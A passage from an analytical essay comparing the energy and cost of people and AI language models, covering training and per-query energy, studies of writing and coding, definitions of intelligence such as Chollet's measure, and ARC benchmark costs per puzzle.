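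Counting only the food energy used during the hour gives a much lower figure. A body that uses 2,000 kcal a day runs at about 97 watts, so an hour of work takes 0.097 kWh, of which the brain uses 0.02 kWh.

Food is also a small part of the energy that people in rich countries use. *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2024) cites US consumption of 88,200 kWh per person in 2022, including fuel for transport, heating and industry. At that rate, 20 years of upbringing takes about 1.8 million kWh, a hundred times the energy in the food eaten over those years. Sixty years of consumption at the same rate, spread over 80,000 working hours, comes to 66 kWh per working hour. Estimates for an hour of human work therefore range from 0.02 to 66 kWh, depending on which energy use is counted.

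### The energy to train a model

OpenAI has not published the energy it used to train GPT-4. *Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development* (Cheung, Kaul and colleagues, 2025) uses a figure of 50 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 50 million kWh. *The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query* (Kron, 2026) cites an estimate of 12,456 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, based on electricity that emits 240 grams per kWh, which implies 52 GWh. Both figures probably come from the same writer, Kasper Ludvigsen, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) cites a much lower figure of 7.2 GWh.

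A figure of 50,000 kWh for training GPT-4 also circulates. It is exactly one-thousandth of 50 GWh, so somebody probably wrote kilowatt-hours for megawatt-hours. It can't be right, because GPT-3 took 1,287,000 kWh and the usual estimates put GPT-4's training at 70 to 100 times as much computation. In Altman's comparison, the lower figure would make GPT-4's training equal to the food energy of three upbringings, instead of about 2,900 at 50 GWh.

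Training newer models may have taken far more energy. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 310 GWh. All these figures come from guesses about chips and running times, and they cover at most the training of the finished model, not the experiments before it.

### The energy of an answer

Estimates of energy per query have become more consistent. In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published estimates from 13 sources and adjusted them all to cover the servers plus the building's cooling and power supply. The typical value for a short chat answer is 0.34 watt-hours (Wh, thousandths of a kWh). Five estimates for ordinary chat services lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. A widely quoted figure from 2023 was about 3 Wh.

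Longer tasks use much more energy. Bahi gives 4.7 Wh for an answer from a reasoning model, with a range of 1.1 to 34 Wh, and 150 Wh for a task given to an AI agent, which may call the model many times. The agent figure is the least certain because it relies on one analyst's record of his own use and on guesses about the energy needed to reread stored text.

None of these values includes training. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) also excludes training and estimates a median of 0.31 Wh per query for large models. In June 2025, Altman gave a figure of 0.34 Wh for the average ChatGPT query but did not say what it covered.

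The next table shows how long a person takes to use as much energy as the model, under three ways of counting the person's food.

| Model's task | Energy | Brain only, 20 watts | Whole body, 97 watts | Childhood and career, 0.64 kWh an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 1 minute | 13 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 14 minutes | 3 minutes | 27 seconds |
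| Agent's task | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 14 minutes |

A person who needs longer than the time shown uses more energy than the model. Altman's second comparison therefore favours the model when an answer takes a person several minutes to write, but not for questions a person can answer at once. Someone who knows the capital of Peru can say it in two seconds, and their brain uses about a thirtieth of the model's 0.34 Wh in that time.

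### When use overtakes training

If training a language model takes energy F and each use takes energy v, then use has taken as much energy as training after F/v uses. This number depends on the estimate of training energy and on the kind of work.

| Training energy | Short answers | Reasoning answers | Agents' tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 GWh (low estimate for GPT-4) | 21 billion | 1.5 billion | 48 million |
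| 50 GWh (usual estimate for GPT-4) | 147 billion | 11 billion | 330 million |
| 310 GWh (estimate for Grok 4) | 910 billion | 66 billion | 2.1 billion |

OpenAI said that ChatGPT handled about 2.5 billion queries a day in July 2025. If one model gave a short answer to every query, total use would exceed training after 8 days, two months or a year, reading down the first column.

According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a model that answers a billion queries a day uses as much energy answering them within a few weeks as it took to train. This takes three weeks if training used 7.2 GWh and the answers are short, but nearly five months if training used 50 GWh.

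Short answers are a poor guide to average energy use, however. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a billion queries a day need 0.7 GWh, more than twice what their median of 0.31 Wh would suggest, presumably because long queries raise the average. If a tenth of the queries are long, demand rises to 1.7 GWh a day, and use overtakes a training run of 50 GWh in about a month. Because total use depends on the mean, dividing training energy by the median energy per query overestimates how many queries it takes for use to overtake training.

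Researchers at the University of Rhode Island made a much higher estimate. According to DIGITIMES, they calculated that GPT-5 would use up to 45 GWh a day, or 18 Wh per query, if it handled all of ChatGPT's queries. At that rate, the energy used for queries would exceed 50 GWh of training energy in little more than a day. The researchers multiplied response times by the hardware's power and warned that actual consumption might differ.

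Small models need fewer uses before the total energy spent on queries equals the energy spent on training. Sasha Luccioni, Yacine Jernite and Emma Strubell made the best-known measurement in *Power Hungry Processing* (2024), for an open family of models called BLOOMz. The largest one they tested, with 7 billion parameters, took 51,686 kWh to train and 7,571 kWh to fine-tune (adapt with further training). It used about 0.0001 kWh per query on short tasks such as classifying or summarising a text, so its queries matched the energy used for training and fine-tuning after 593 million uses. The smallest version, with 560 million parameters, reached that point after 205 million.

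Unlike the estimates for GPT-4, these crossing points come from measured energy, but they are probably too low for a busy commercial service. Luccioni and colleagues ran queries one at a time, as Bahi notes. Large services process many at once and use less energy on each, so they reach the crossing later.

### How many queries GPT-4 answered

Dividing GPT-4's training among its queries requires an estimate of the number of queries, and estimates differ by more than a factor of 200. Cheung and colleagues assume 5.68 billion, based on the lifetime of GPT-3. Kron estimates 1.4 trillion from ChatGPT's published user numbers between March 2023 and May 2025, but gives 0.9 trillion elsewhere in the same paper. Adding up Kron's own table of users and queries yields only about 0.54 trillion. That total overstates the number of queries GPT-4 answered through ChatGPT, because GPT-4 did not answer all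 ChatGPT requests, but it leaves out the queries GPT-4 received from other companies' software.

Spread over 5.68 billion queries, 50 GWh of training adds 8.8 Wh to each query. Over 540 billion queries it adds 0.09 Wh, about a quarter of the energy used to generate a short answer, and over 1.4 trillion it adds 0.04 Wh.

Kron's carbon calculation divides 10,000 tonnes of training emissions by the number of queries, but the printed equation uses a thousand times too many queries, so its result is a thousand times too small. The correct training share is 0.007 grams per query at 1.4 trillion queries and 0.019 grams at 0.54 trillion.

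### Studies of writing, drawing and programming

In a 2023 preprint, Tomlinson, Black and colleagues claimed that AI emits far less carbon than people do when writing a page or drawing a picture. *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating* (2024) is the peer-reviewed version. They assumed that OpenAI fully retrained GPT-3 every month, emitting 552 tonnes each time, and that ChatGPT answered 300 million queries a month. Training then adds 1.84 grams to each query. Running the model adds 0.38 grams, according to an informal online estimate, for a total of 2.2 grams.

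"The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans" estimates a human writer's emissions by dividing the yearly emissions of an average US resident, 15 tonnes, by all the hours in the year, which gives 1.7 kg an hour. At 300 words an hour, a 250-word page takes 50 minutes and emits about 1,400 grams. For an average resident of India, the figure is about 180 grams. The paper concludes that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less per page. Dividing its rounded figures gives smaller ratios, from about 80 to 900, perhaps because one query can produce more than a page.

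"The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans" counts the emissions from training the model but not those from the writer's childhood. This favours the writer, so counting both would widen the gap. If an American child emits as much as an adult, and 60 years of emissions are spread over 80,000 working hours, each hour accounts for about 11 kg of CO2e and each page for 9.4 kg, nearly seven times the paper's estimate of 1.4 kg per page.

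To estimate a human illustrator's emissions, Tomlinson and colleagues divided the average price of a commissioned picture, $200, by an hourly rate of $62.50. This gave 3.2 hours of work, or 5,500 grams for a US resident. They put the image generator Midjourney at 1.9 grams, based on a remark by its chief executive about the computation involved. That figure excludes training. For DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, they reused their ChatGPT figure of 2.2 grams, which includes training. Their ratios of human to AI emissions range from 310 to 2,900.

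Tomlinson told UC Irvine (2023) that AI is "a train wreck" compared with a word processor, but does the job of a human collaborator. The ranking therefore assumes that a person would otherwise have done the whole job.

Three of the same researchers joined Ren in the later study, which left out preparation for both the model and the person. They compared Llama-3-70B, a medium-sized open model from Meta, with a person writing a 500-word page. The model used 0.020 kWh. At 300 words an hour, the person needs 1.67 hours, and an average American's home electricity use over that time is 0.85 kWh, or 44 times as much. Counting all US energy use instead of home electricity raises the ratio to about 860. For a resident of India the ratio is only 3.4, so a model that used four times as much energy as Llama-3-70B would use more than the Indian writer. Ren and colleagues warn that larger models may do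 so.

Ren and colleagues also compared the price of producing the page, which was $12.08 at the US minimum wage and $0.08 at the highest price OpenAI then charged. Both prices include part of the one-time cost, since a wage has to support the worker's life and a model's price may recover some of the cost of training it. They add that OpenAI may be subsidising its prices.

Cheung and colleagues found the opposite ranking. They gave GPT-4 twelve problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. If its code failed the tests, the model received the errors and tried again, for up to five queries. If it still failed, it got a human hint and up to three more queries. Solving the problems this way used on average 33 times as much energy as people did, with a range of 20 to 44 times.

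Most of this gap comes from how the comparison counts energy. For the person, it includes only a laptop drawing 4 watts and a small addition for running the code, leaving out the programmer's food and home. For the model, it counts 2.2 Wh of use and 8.8 Wh of training per query, assuming the training energy is spread over 5.68 billion queries. At 0.34 Wh of use and 0.09 Wh of training per query, six queries take 2.6 Wh, and the laptop needs about another 1.2 Wh while a person helps. The manual route takes 2.0 Wh, so the ratio falls from 33 to about 2, if these queries resemble short chat answers.

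The study also estimates the programmers' time. They averaged 27 minutes per problem on their own. With GPT-4, they still needed about 18 minutes to write hints and finish incomplete code. If each hour of a person's time counts as 0.64 kWh for food, the assisted route now uses slightly less energy than the manual one, 0.26 kWh per problem compared with 0.29, even with training counted at 8.8 Wh a query.

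Kron's more recent estimate for GPT-4 multiplies the computation per token by the carbon emitted per unit of computation. A query of 1,000 tokens emits 0.44 grams, and one of 30,000 tokens, such as a coding request with a file attached, emits 13 grams. After the correction above, training adds at most 0.02 grams per query, or about 4 per cent of the figure for the shorter query. Training made up 83 per cent of Tomlinson and colleagues' total, but they spread it over 300 million queries, while Kron spread it over hundreds of billions.

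### What changes when a model does the work

Tomlinson and colleagues' ratios do not measure how far emissions would fall if a model wrote the page, because the writer would still eat, heat a home and travel to work. A brain uses almost the same power whether a person is writing or daydreaming, so writing the page adds almost nothing to how much food the writer needs.

If the writer uses a laptop, whether writing the page emits less than asking ChatGPT depends on how much power the laptop draws. Tomlinson and colleagues assume 75 watts, which gives 27 grams for the page, so leaving the laptop off and asking ChatGPT saves about 25 grams. With Cheung and colleagues' 4-watt laptop, writing the page emits only 1.5 grams. That is less than the 2.2 grams for the query, but more than the 0.38 grams for running ChatGPT if the emissions from training are left out because they have already occurred.

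Ren and colleagues defend counting the worker's whole footprint. They argue that a company that hires someone rents part of that person's life and pays a salary that supports all of it. This is average accounting, which suits the question of what it takes to sustain the people who write a country's documents. It doesn't measure how emissions would change next month if a company bought a chatbot, because the people would still be alive. Their footprint would shrink only if there were fewer of them or they consumed less, and neither follows from automating a page. Treating a smaller population as the saving would also bring back the objection of Vembu and others in its strongest form.

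How the writer spends the saved time affects emissions more than the query does. A 20-kilometre drive in an ordinary petrol car emits about 4 kg of CO2, nearly three times the estimate for a person writing the page. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that freed time may lead to new environmental impacts, but they don't include any in their comparison.

If the writer uses the saved time to write more, it makes more sense to count part of their footprint for each working hour, because that footprint is then spread over more pages. Nearly all the energy per page then depends on the minutes a person still spends on it. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate that an American who takes a minute to type the request and waits a few seconds emits 30 grams, about 15 times as much as the AI. Another ten minutes of checking and correcting would add about 285 grams. The assisted page would total about 320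 grams, compared with 1,400 for a page written without AI, a four- or fivefold advantage instead of one in the hundreds.

Poor drafts can remove even that advantage. If the writer spends eleven minutes requesting and reading each draft and rejects four out of five, the accepted page takes 55 minutes, compared with 50 to write it by hand. The electricity used by the five queries hardly matters. In the programming study, GPT-4's code still failed some tests on half the problems after the human hint, and people had to finish it. Current models would probably need less help, though they may also use more energy per attempt.

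Neither study of writing measured the quality of the text. Tomlinson and colleagues assume that the AI's text is good enough for its purpose, and Ren and colleagues say they compare only resources. Without a common standard for an acceptable page, a lower figure per page may only reflect worse writing.

### The ranking under each rule

The last table compares a person and a model each writing one 500-word page, assuming that both pages are acceptable and that nobody checks them. The person takes 100 minutes. The model uses 2.3 Wh, and its training took 50 GWh. The 2.3 Wh figure is Bahi's value for a long chat answer and rests on a single source.

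| What counts | Person, Wh | Model, Wh | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| All food of childhood, or all training, charged to one page | 17 million | 50 billion | Person |
| Childhood and career food over 80,000 hours; training over 0.54 trillion queries | 1,060 | 2.4 | Model |
| Food for the 100 minutes; no training | 160 | 2.3 | Model |
| The brain's share of that food; no training | 33 | 2.3 | Model |
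| A 4-watt laptop; no training | 6.8 | 2.3 | Model |
| A 4-watt laptop; training over 5.68 billion queries | 6.8 | 11 | Person |
| Only what the page adds, written by hand | about 0 | 2.3 | Person |

If all the one-time energy is counted up front, the person is more efficient by a factor of about 2,900. The model becomes more efficient once its training energy is spread over enough pages. At 1.06 kWh of food a page, people would have to write 47 million pages to use the 50 GWh that training took, which is the life's work of about 980 writers. In July 2025 ChatGPT received that many queries about every half hour, although few were requests for a full page.

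Altman's claim about trained models and answers corresponds to the third and fourth rows, where it holds for a page of text. Ren and colleagues' higher figure of 20 Wh per page would leave those two rows unchanged but make the person more efficient in the fifth.

An agent that researched the page before writing it could reverse the order in those rows too. At 150 Wh, it would use more than four times as much energy as the writer's brain and about as much as the writer's whole body. Bahi's range for an agent's task is 60 to 290 Wh, which includes the body's 160 Wh, so we can't tell from present figures whether the agent or the body uses less.

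## How measures of intelligence treat past costs

Electricity per page measures what a writer or a model uses, not how intelligent they are. Anyone who defines intelligence also has to decide which costs to count, but few people discuss this choice. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) reviews six kinds of definition, including the ability to earn rewards and efficiency at learning, and judges them by closeness to ordinary usage, exactness, usefulness to science and simplicity. None of these criteria concerns resources, although definitions that count different costs can rank the same minds in opposite orders.

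### Definitions that leave preparation free

Two AI researchers, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, collected about 70 definitions and condensed them into one. Intelligence, they wrote in 2007, measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also gave it a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, a rule that chooses its next action based on everything it has seen so far. Each μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones.

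The formula doesn't include the resources used to make or run an agent, so two agents that always act alike get the same score. The three programs in the kilowatt-hour example would tie, and Block's conversation machine would score as high in conversation as its programmers. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter calls AIXI, cannot run on any computer. Ray Kurzweil's definition, which *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* quotes from Legg's collection, mentions limited resources, including time, but doesn't specify whether they include the resources spent on preparation.

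Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian brought in the running cost in 1995 with a property they called bounded optimality. They fix a machine M, with its speed and memory, and consider every program l that can run on it. The best program is

l_opt = argmax_l V(Agent(l, M), E, U),

where E is the environment and U says how good each outcome is. Their example was an automatic mail sorter, which has to decide where each letter goes before a deadline. A crude method of reading addresses may be the best one if the letters arrive fast enough.

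The machine sets a limit on v, but a program gains nothing by using less than the limit. Resources used in design don't count at all. In the kilowatt-hour example, a machine that can use 0.1 kWh per answer could run both the hand-built program and the learned one. If the learned program answered slightly better, it would rank higher despite the 100,000 kWh used to train it. The formal definitions of security that Bernstein and Lange criticised also ignore the resources needed to find a program, so they cover programs that nobody could find in practice. This does little harm to Russell and Subramanian's purpose, which was to give designers a target rather than to rank the designers.

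### Hanson's production function

In 2008, Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's proposal to divide optimization power by resources used. He wanted a production function, which economists use to calculate output from the quantity of each input, such as wheat from land, labour and fertiliser. The function shows how much output an extra unit of one input adds when the others stay the same. Dividing by "resources" loses this information because it merges all the inputs into a single number.

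A production function would keep F and v apart. Jones's results for Hex are close to one, since they show the playing strength that each combination of training and search produces. Hanson admitted that grouping the inputs would be hard, and that identifying which of them count as a system's intelligence would be harder still. He pointed out that this is difficult even for people, though many researchers have compared people's IQ with their output on various tasks.

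Yudkowsky replied that Hanson's method also divides, because it compares a small change in output with a small change in an input. He doubted that the method suited the products of thought, since two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, and if he draws on a thousand memories to write an essay, no memory can replace another. He also wanted to measure a mind from the outside, without assuming what it wants or how its parts work. If a mind would give up two units of processing power for one of memory, an observer can't tell whether memory is really worth twice as much or whether the mind uses its processors badly.

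The ordering that Yudkowsky settled for, which compares what systems do with the same resources, leaves many pairs unranked when there are two kinds of cost. If A took more preparation than B but needs less at each use, neither ranks ahead until someone specifies N, the number of uses. These unranked pairs are exactly the cases where the rule for charging past costs matters.

Hanson's method seems to work better for systems that engineers can build in many sizes, like Jones's networks. A single mind gives only one point on the curve. Nobody can, for example, produce a person with a tenth of the evolution behind them and measure how much worse they do.

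### Chollet's measure

The most detailed attempt to count preparation is *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In his account, only a system that learns can be intelligent, not the "skill program" it produces. A training algorithm, for example, is a system, and the game-playing network it produces is a skill program.

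Chess skill is good evidence of intelligence in a person but poor evidence in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it and could probably learn other things. A chess program may owe its skill entirely to its programmers. Developers can "buy" any level of skill, as Chollet puts it, by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data.

To charge for what they buy, he uses algorithmic complexity. H(s) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints s, and H(s | r) is that length when the program gets r for free. Let Sol be the shortest program that does a task well enough, and IS the learning system before training. The system's priors, the knowledge it starts with, are

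P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS)] / H(Sol),

or the fraction of the solution that the system already contains. Its experience is

E = Σ_t [H(Sol | IS_t) − H(Sol | IS_t, data_t)] / H(Sol).

Here IS_t is the system at step t of its training, and data_t is what it receives at that step. Each term measures the information that is relevant to the solution and new to the system. If a slow learner needs to see the same thing ten times, all ten exposures count, but repetitions that a fast learner doesn't need add nothing.

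The third quantity is the generalisation difficulty,

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS) / H(Sol),

where TrainSol is the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. GD is the fraction of the solution that is still missing after someone combines TrainSol with what the system knew at the start. It is zero if the simplest rule that fits the past also handles the future. The intelligence of the system is then

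I = Avg_T [ ω_T × θ_T × Σ_C Pr(C) × GD / (P + E) ].

The average is over a chosen set of tasks T. For each task, θ_T is the level of skill that counts as good enough, and ω_T is the value we place on reaching it. The sum is over every course of training C that gets the system to that level, weighted by its probability, so a learner that succeeds half the time gets about half the credit.

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, ω_T × θ_T is 1, and five systems always learn the task when trained.

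| System | P | E | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| Slow learner, which needs everything three times | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Learner with 300 more bits of the solution built in | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Learner with examples of every kind of situation | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Program with the whole solution built in | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five have the same skill. The last two score zero because their developers bought it, one with data and the other with priors.

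The measure counts information but not the energy or computation used to learn or apply the skill. Chollet lists these as possible additions, along with time and the risks a learner runs while gathering experience. The formula also leaves out the number of later uses, and in effect it counts information in full at the start, though only the relevant part. Facts about geography add almost nothing to the total when a system learns chess. But a fact that helps with a thousand tasks counts in full against each one, whereas Shapley's method would split it among them.

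Chollet also exempts one kind of prior. People inherit assumptions about how to learn, such as the expectation that causes come before effects, and he argues that a test shouldn't correct for these because "they *are* intelligence". He would correct only for inherited knowledge about the world. In a footnote he concedes that the boundary is subjective, since knowledge helps with learning. Our ability to find our way around a flat space, for example, could fall on either side.

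Pretraining gives a language model the ability to pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt, as well as facts. If a measure of intelligence does not count an inherited learning strategy against a person, it should not count this ability against the model, only the facts. Nobody knows how to separate the two in a trained network.

The formula also has a technical weakness. Gurevich (2024) points out in *On a measure of intelligence* that H depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes H by at most a fixed number of bits. Theorists usually ignore this difference, but it can be enormous, and it changes Chollet's ratios. Suppose that in another language every H in the example is a million bits longer. The fast learner then scores about 1,430, the slow learner 590, and each of the other three 1,000, so the slow learner now ranks below the program with the answer built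 in.

Gurevich adds that no computer program can calculate H, or even approximate it to within a fixed error. He likes the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency but finds the formalism unconvincing. Chollet presents the formula as a useful guide and doesn't claim it is the only valid definition. To compare systems in practice, he recommends choosing ones with similar priors, setting a skill level, and finding out which reaches it with the least experience.

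### Evolution in bits

In another footnote, Chollet describes evolution as an extremely low-bandwidth way to pass information from the environment into the genome. It can record only what affects survival and stays the same for a very long time. He concludes that people can't have inherited a vast amount of specifically human knowledge. This suggests measuring evolution's contribution in bits, not in computation.

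Measuring past costs in FLOP and in bits ranks humans and GPT-3 in opposite orders. If evolution's 10^41 FLOP is divided only among people, each person's share is 10^30 FLOP, about three million times the computation of GPT-3's final training run. But the human genome holds at most 6 × 10^9 bits, while GPT-3's 175 billion weights, at 16 bits each, take up 2.8 × 10^12 bits, nearly 500 times as many. The useful part of the genome is probably much smaller. In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated that natural selection had accumulated about 10^8 bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began. On these figures, evolution used about 10^33 FLOP per bit accumulated.

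Counting bits of information instead of computation avoids some of the hardest choices about evolution. The number of worms and other animals that lived and died along the way doesn't matter, because a person inherits the information in one genome. The number of planets where intelligence never evolved hardly matters either. If the odds of success were one in 10^1000, including the failures would multiply the computation by 10^1000 but add only about 3,300 bits.

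However, a fair comparison has to add a person's upbringing to the genome, because GPT-3's weights already include what it learned from its training text. The result depends on what counts as experience. A child who hears and reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 150 million words in 20 years, less than a thousandth of what GPT-3 did. But the eyes send the brain something like 10 million bits a second, or about 4 × 10^15 bits over 20 years of waking life, which is nearly a thousand times the size of GPT-3's training text. Chollet would count only the new and relevant bits in either case, and nobody can calculate how many there are.

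A short message can also take a great deal of work to find. Finding a 56-bit DES key by trial, for example, takes 2^55 attempts on average. Counting evolution in bits therefore helps measure how well a mind learns from what it has, which is what the teacher asks about the two pupils. But the number of bits is a poor measure of the computation needed to produce such a mind.

### The ARC puzzles

Chollet designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), on which test-takers' priors and experience should differ as little as possible. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and the test-taker must work out the rule and draw the grid that pairs with a new one. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the puzzles in the final test are secret. All of them require only what children know by about the age of four, such as that objects hold together and that small numbers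 can be compared. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that two people who tried the original secret puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent.

The test counts only correct answers, so ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, also publishes each system's cost per puzzle. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* calls the relation between this cost and the score "a key measure of efficiency". The cost is what the tester pays to run the system on the puzzles. For a commercial model, this is the price of the tokens, which may recover some of the developer's spending, but pretraining doesn't appear as a cost.

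CompressARC, described in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025), has no pretraining to leave out. This network of 76,000 parameters starts from random settings on every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone. It looks for the shortest description of the whole puzzle, including the missing grid. A description that captures the rule is shorter than one that lists every square, so the shortest one should fill in the missing grid correctly. With 2,000 training steps per puzzle, which take about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card, CompressARC solved 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 it solved 4 per cent.

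The network still had a one-time cost in its design. Liao and Gu say that they heavily engineered it and used the public training puzzles to improve it. For example, turning a puzzle round or swapping its colours makes no difference to the network, so it never has to learn that these changes don't matter. A standard network that also trained on one puzzle at a time solved 0.75 per cent. Another entry in their comparison needed no training and solved 40 per cent of a secret set by searching through combinations of rules that people had written. Chollet's P would include this work, but the cost per puzzle and the amount of training data do not.

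Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, presented the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which applies its 7 million parameters repeatedly to improve its answer. It solved 45 per cent of ARC-AGI-1. Its developer compares it with language models that score lower despite having more than 10,000 times as many parameters. According to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), models of this type train from scratch on the competition's own puzzles. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM relies on heavy data augmentation, or training on many altered copies of each puzzle.

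TRM is not cheap to run, despite having few parameters. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that reusing the same parameters saves memory but not computation, and that the model also answers many transformed versions of each puzzle and takes a vote among the answers. TRM solved 40 per cent of a semi-private set at $1.76 a puzzle when the ARC Prize Foundation tested it in October 2025. That price probably includes training, since the model learns from the examples in the puzzles it has to solve.

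Large commercial models can now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-1. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Google's model solved 98 per cent at $0.52 a puzzle. The table compares the three, using a rental price of 20 cents an hour for CompressARC's graphics card. Google hasn't published the cost of training Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the last column uses Cottier and colleagues' estimate of $40 million for GPT-4, which is probably too low for Gemini.

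| System | Solved | Price per puzzle tried | Price per puzzle solved | The same, with training charged to a 100-puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20% | $0.07 | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| TRM | 40% | $1.76 | $4.40 | $4.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 | $0.53 | about $408,000 |

Gemini has the highest score and CompressARC the lowest. Ranked from lowest to highest running price per solved puzzle, the order is CompressARC, Gemini, TRM. If the cost of training is charged to the test, the order becomes CompressARC, TRM, Gemini. CompressARC's lead over Gemini in the fourth column depends on the assumed rent and on an easier test, because CompressARC took the public puzzles and the others took hidden ones. It also couldn't solve the other 80 per cent of its puzzles at any price within its 20 minutes.

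Including one-time costs, Gemini becomes cheaper than TRM after about 10 million solved puzzles, or $40 million / ($4.40 − $0.53). Nobody has that many ARC puzzles, but people also use Gemini for other work, and an equivalent amount of that work would bring in only about $5.5 million at the same price. A popular model easily passes that point, so the fourth column is the better guide for its owner. The last column is more relevant to someone who wants to know whether an ARC score required pretraining on much of the internet.

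People can also rank first or last, depending on whether the energy used in their upbringing is counted. Someone who spends five minutes on a puzzle uses about 8 watt-hours of food energy, while CompressARC's graphics card, rated at 200 watts, uses 67. If all the food energy from a 20-year upbringing is counted toward that one puzzle, the person uses 17 million watt-hours.

Running costs have fallen quickly. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) estimates that an early system, which in 2024 had a language model write thousands of candidate programs, cost around $400 a puzzle. Later systems scored 79.6 per cent at $8.42 a puzzle and 77.1 per cent at $2.56. All of them used a pretrained model, and part of the fall came from better models, whose developers had spent more beforehand. Price per puzzle leaves out that earlier spending.

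Developers can also prepare for the test, even though it uses secret puzzles. In 2019 Chollet advised against tasks for which anyone can generate new data at will. The team that won the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, scoring 24 per cent at $0.20 a puzzle, made heavy use of synthetic puzzles, and the $0.20 doesn't include the cost of generating them. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the reasoning of leading models still depends on how well their training covered the subject, so some of the models' skill comes from past spending on training.

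### Reporting the costs separately

One remedy is to report the one-time cost, the per-use cost and the assumed number of uses side by side instead of a single figure. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) provides much of the argument for this. It compares the usual indicators of a network's cost, which are parameters, arithmetic operations and speed, and finds that the ranking of models often depends on which one is used.

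In one example, Dehghani and colleagues changed only the size of the patches into which an image-recognition network cuts each picture. With the smallest patches, the network had 86.5 million parameters and took 7.17 milliseconds per image. With the largest, it had 95.3 million parameters but took 0.11 milliseconds, making it 65 times faster. They consider the parameter count the most misleading indicator. TRM illustrates the problem, since it has a tiny fraction of a large model's parameters but costs more per puzzle.

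Researchers often treat the training cost per use as negligible because most machine-learning work is inference. Dehghani and colleagues object that developers retrain some models constantly and soon replace others, so the training cost is spread over fewer uses than people assume.

Researchers have an incentive to game any measure they compete on, and training time is easy to game. A developer can tune a network to improve quickly and then stall, so that it looks best if the comparison ends early. A claim to nearly match a rival with far less training is not valid if nobody tuned the rival for short training, since the rival might do even better with the same effort. Fixing the quality in advance helps, but a method that reaches one standard first may never reach a slightly higher one.

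Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting every available indicator, plotting curves instead of single points, and limiting claims to the setting of the experiment. Their advice doesn't cover the assumed number of uses, N, which a reader needs to combine F with v. A reader who has F, v and N can replace the developer's N with their own. Curves are also the closest practical approximation to Hanson's production function, because they show what a system could do with more training or more computation per use.

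Reporting separate figures doesn't settle which past work belongs in F. A report on CompressARC could truthfully give its training before the test as zero and never mention the engineering. Reports therefore have to list what F includes and excludes. Developers can still game the figures by moving work into an unreleased teacher model to lower v, or by quoting a flattering N, but a reader who can see all the figures is more likely to notice.

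A contest or a buyer also needs one winner, and three numbers don't determine which one. An organiser can deal with this by announcing N and the required quality before anyone enters. An entrant with a high F and a low v then knows whether the preparation is worthwhile.

The larger obstacle is that few developers publish what they spend on training, but a rough range is often enough. If Gemini 3.1 Pro does work equivalent to solving a billion puzzles in its lifetime, its one-time cost would have to exceed about $3.9 billion for TRM to be cheaper.
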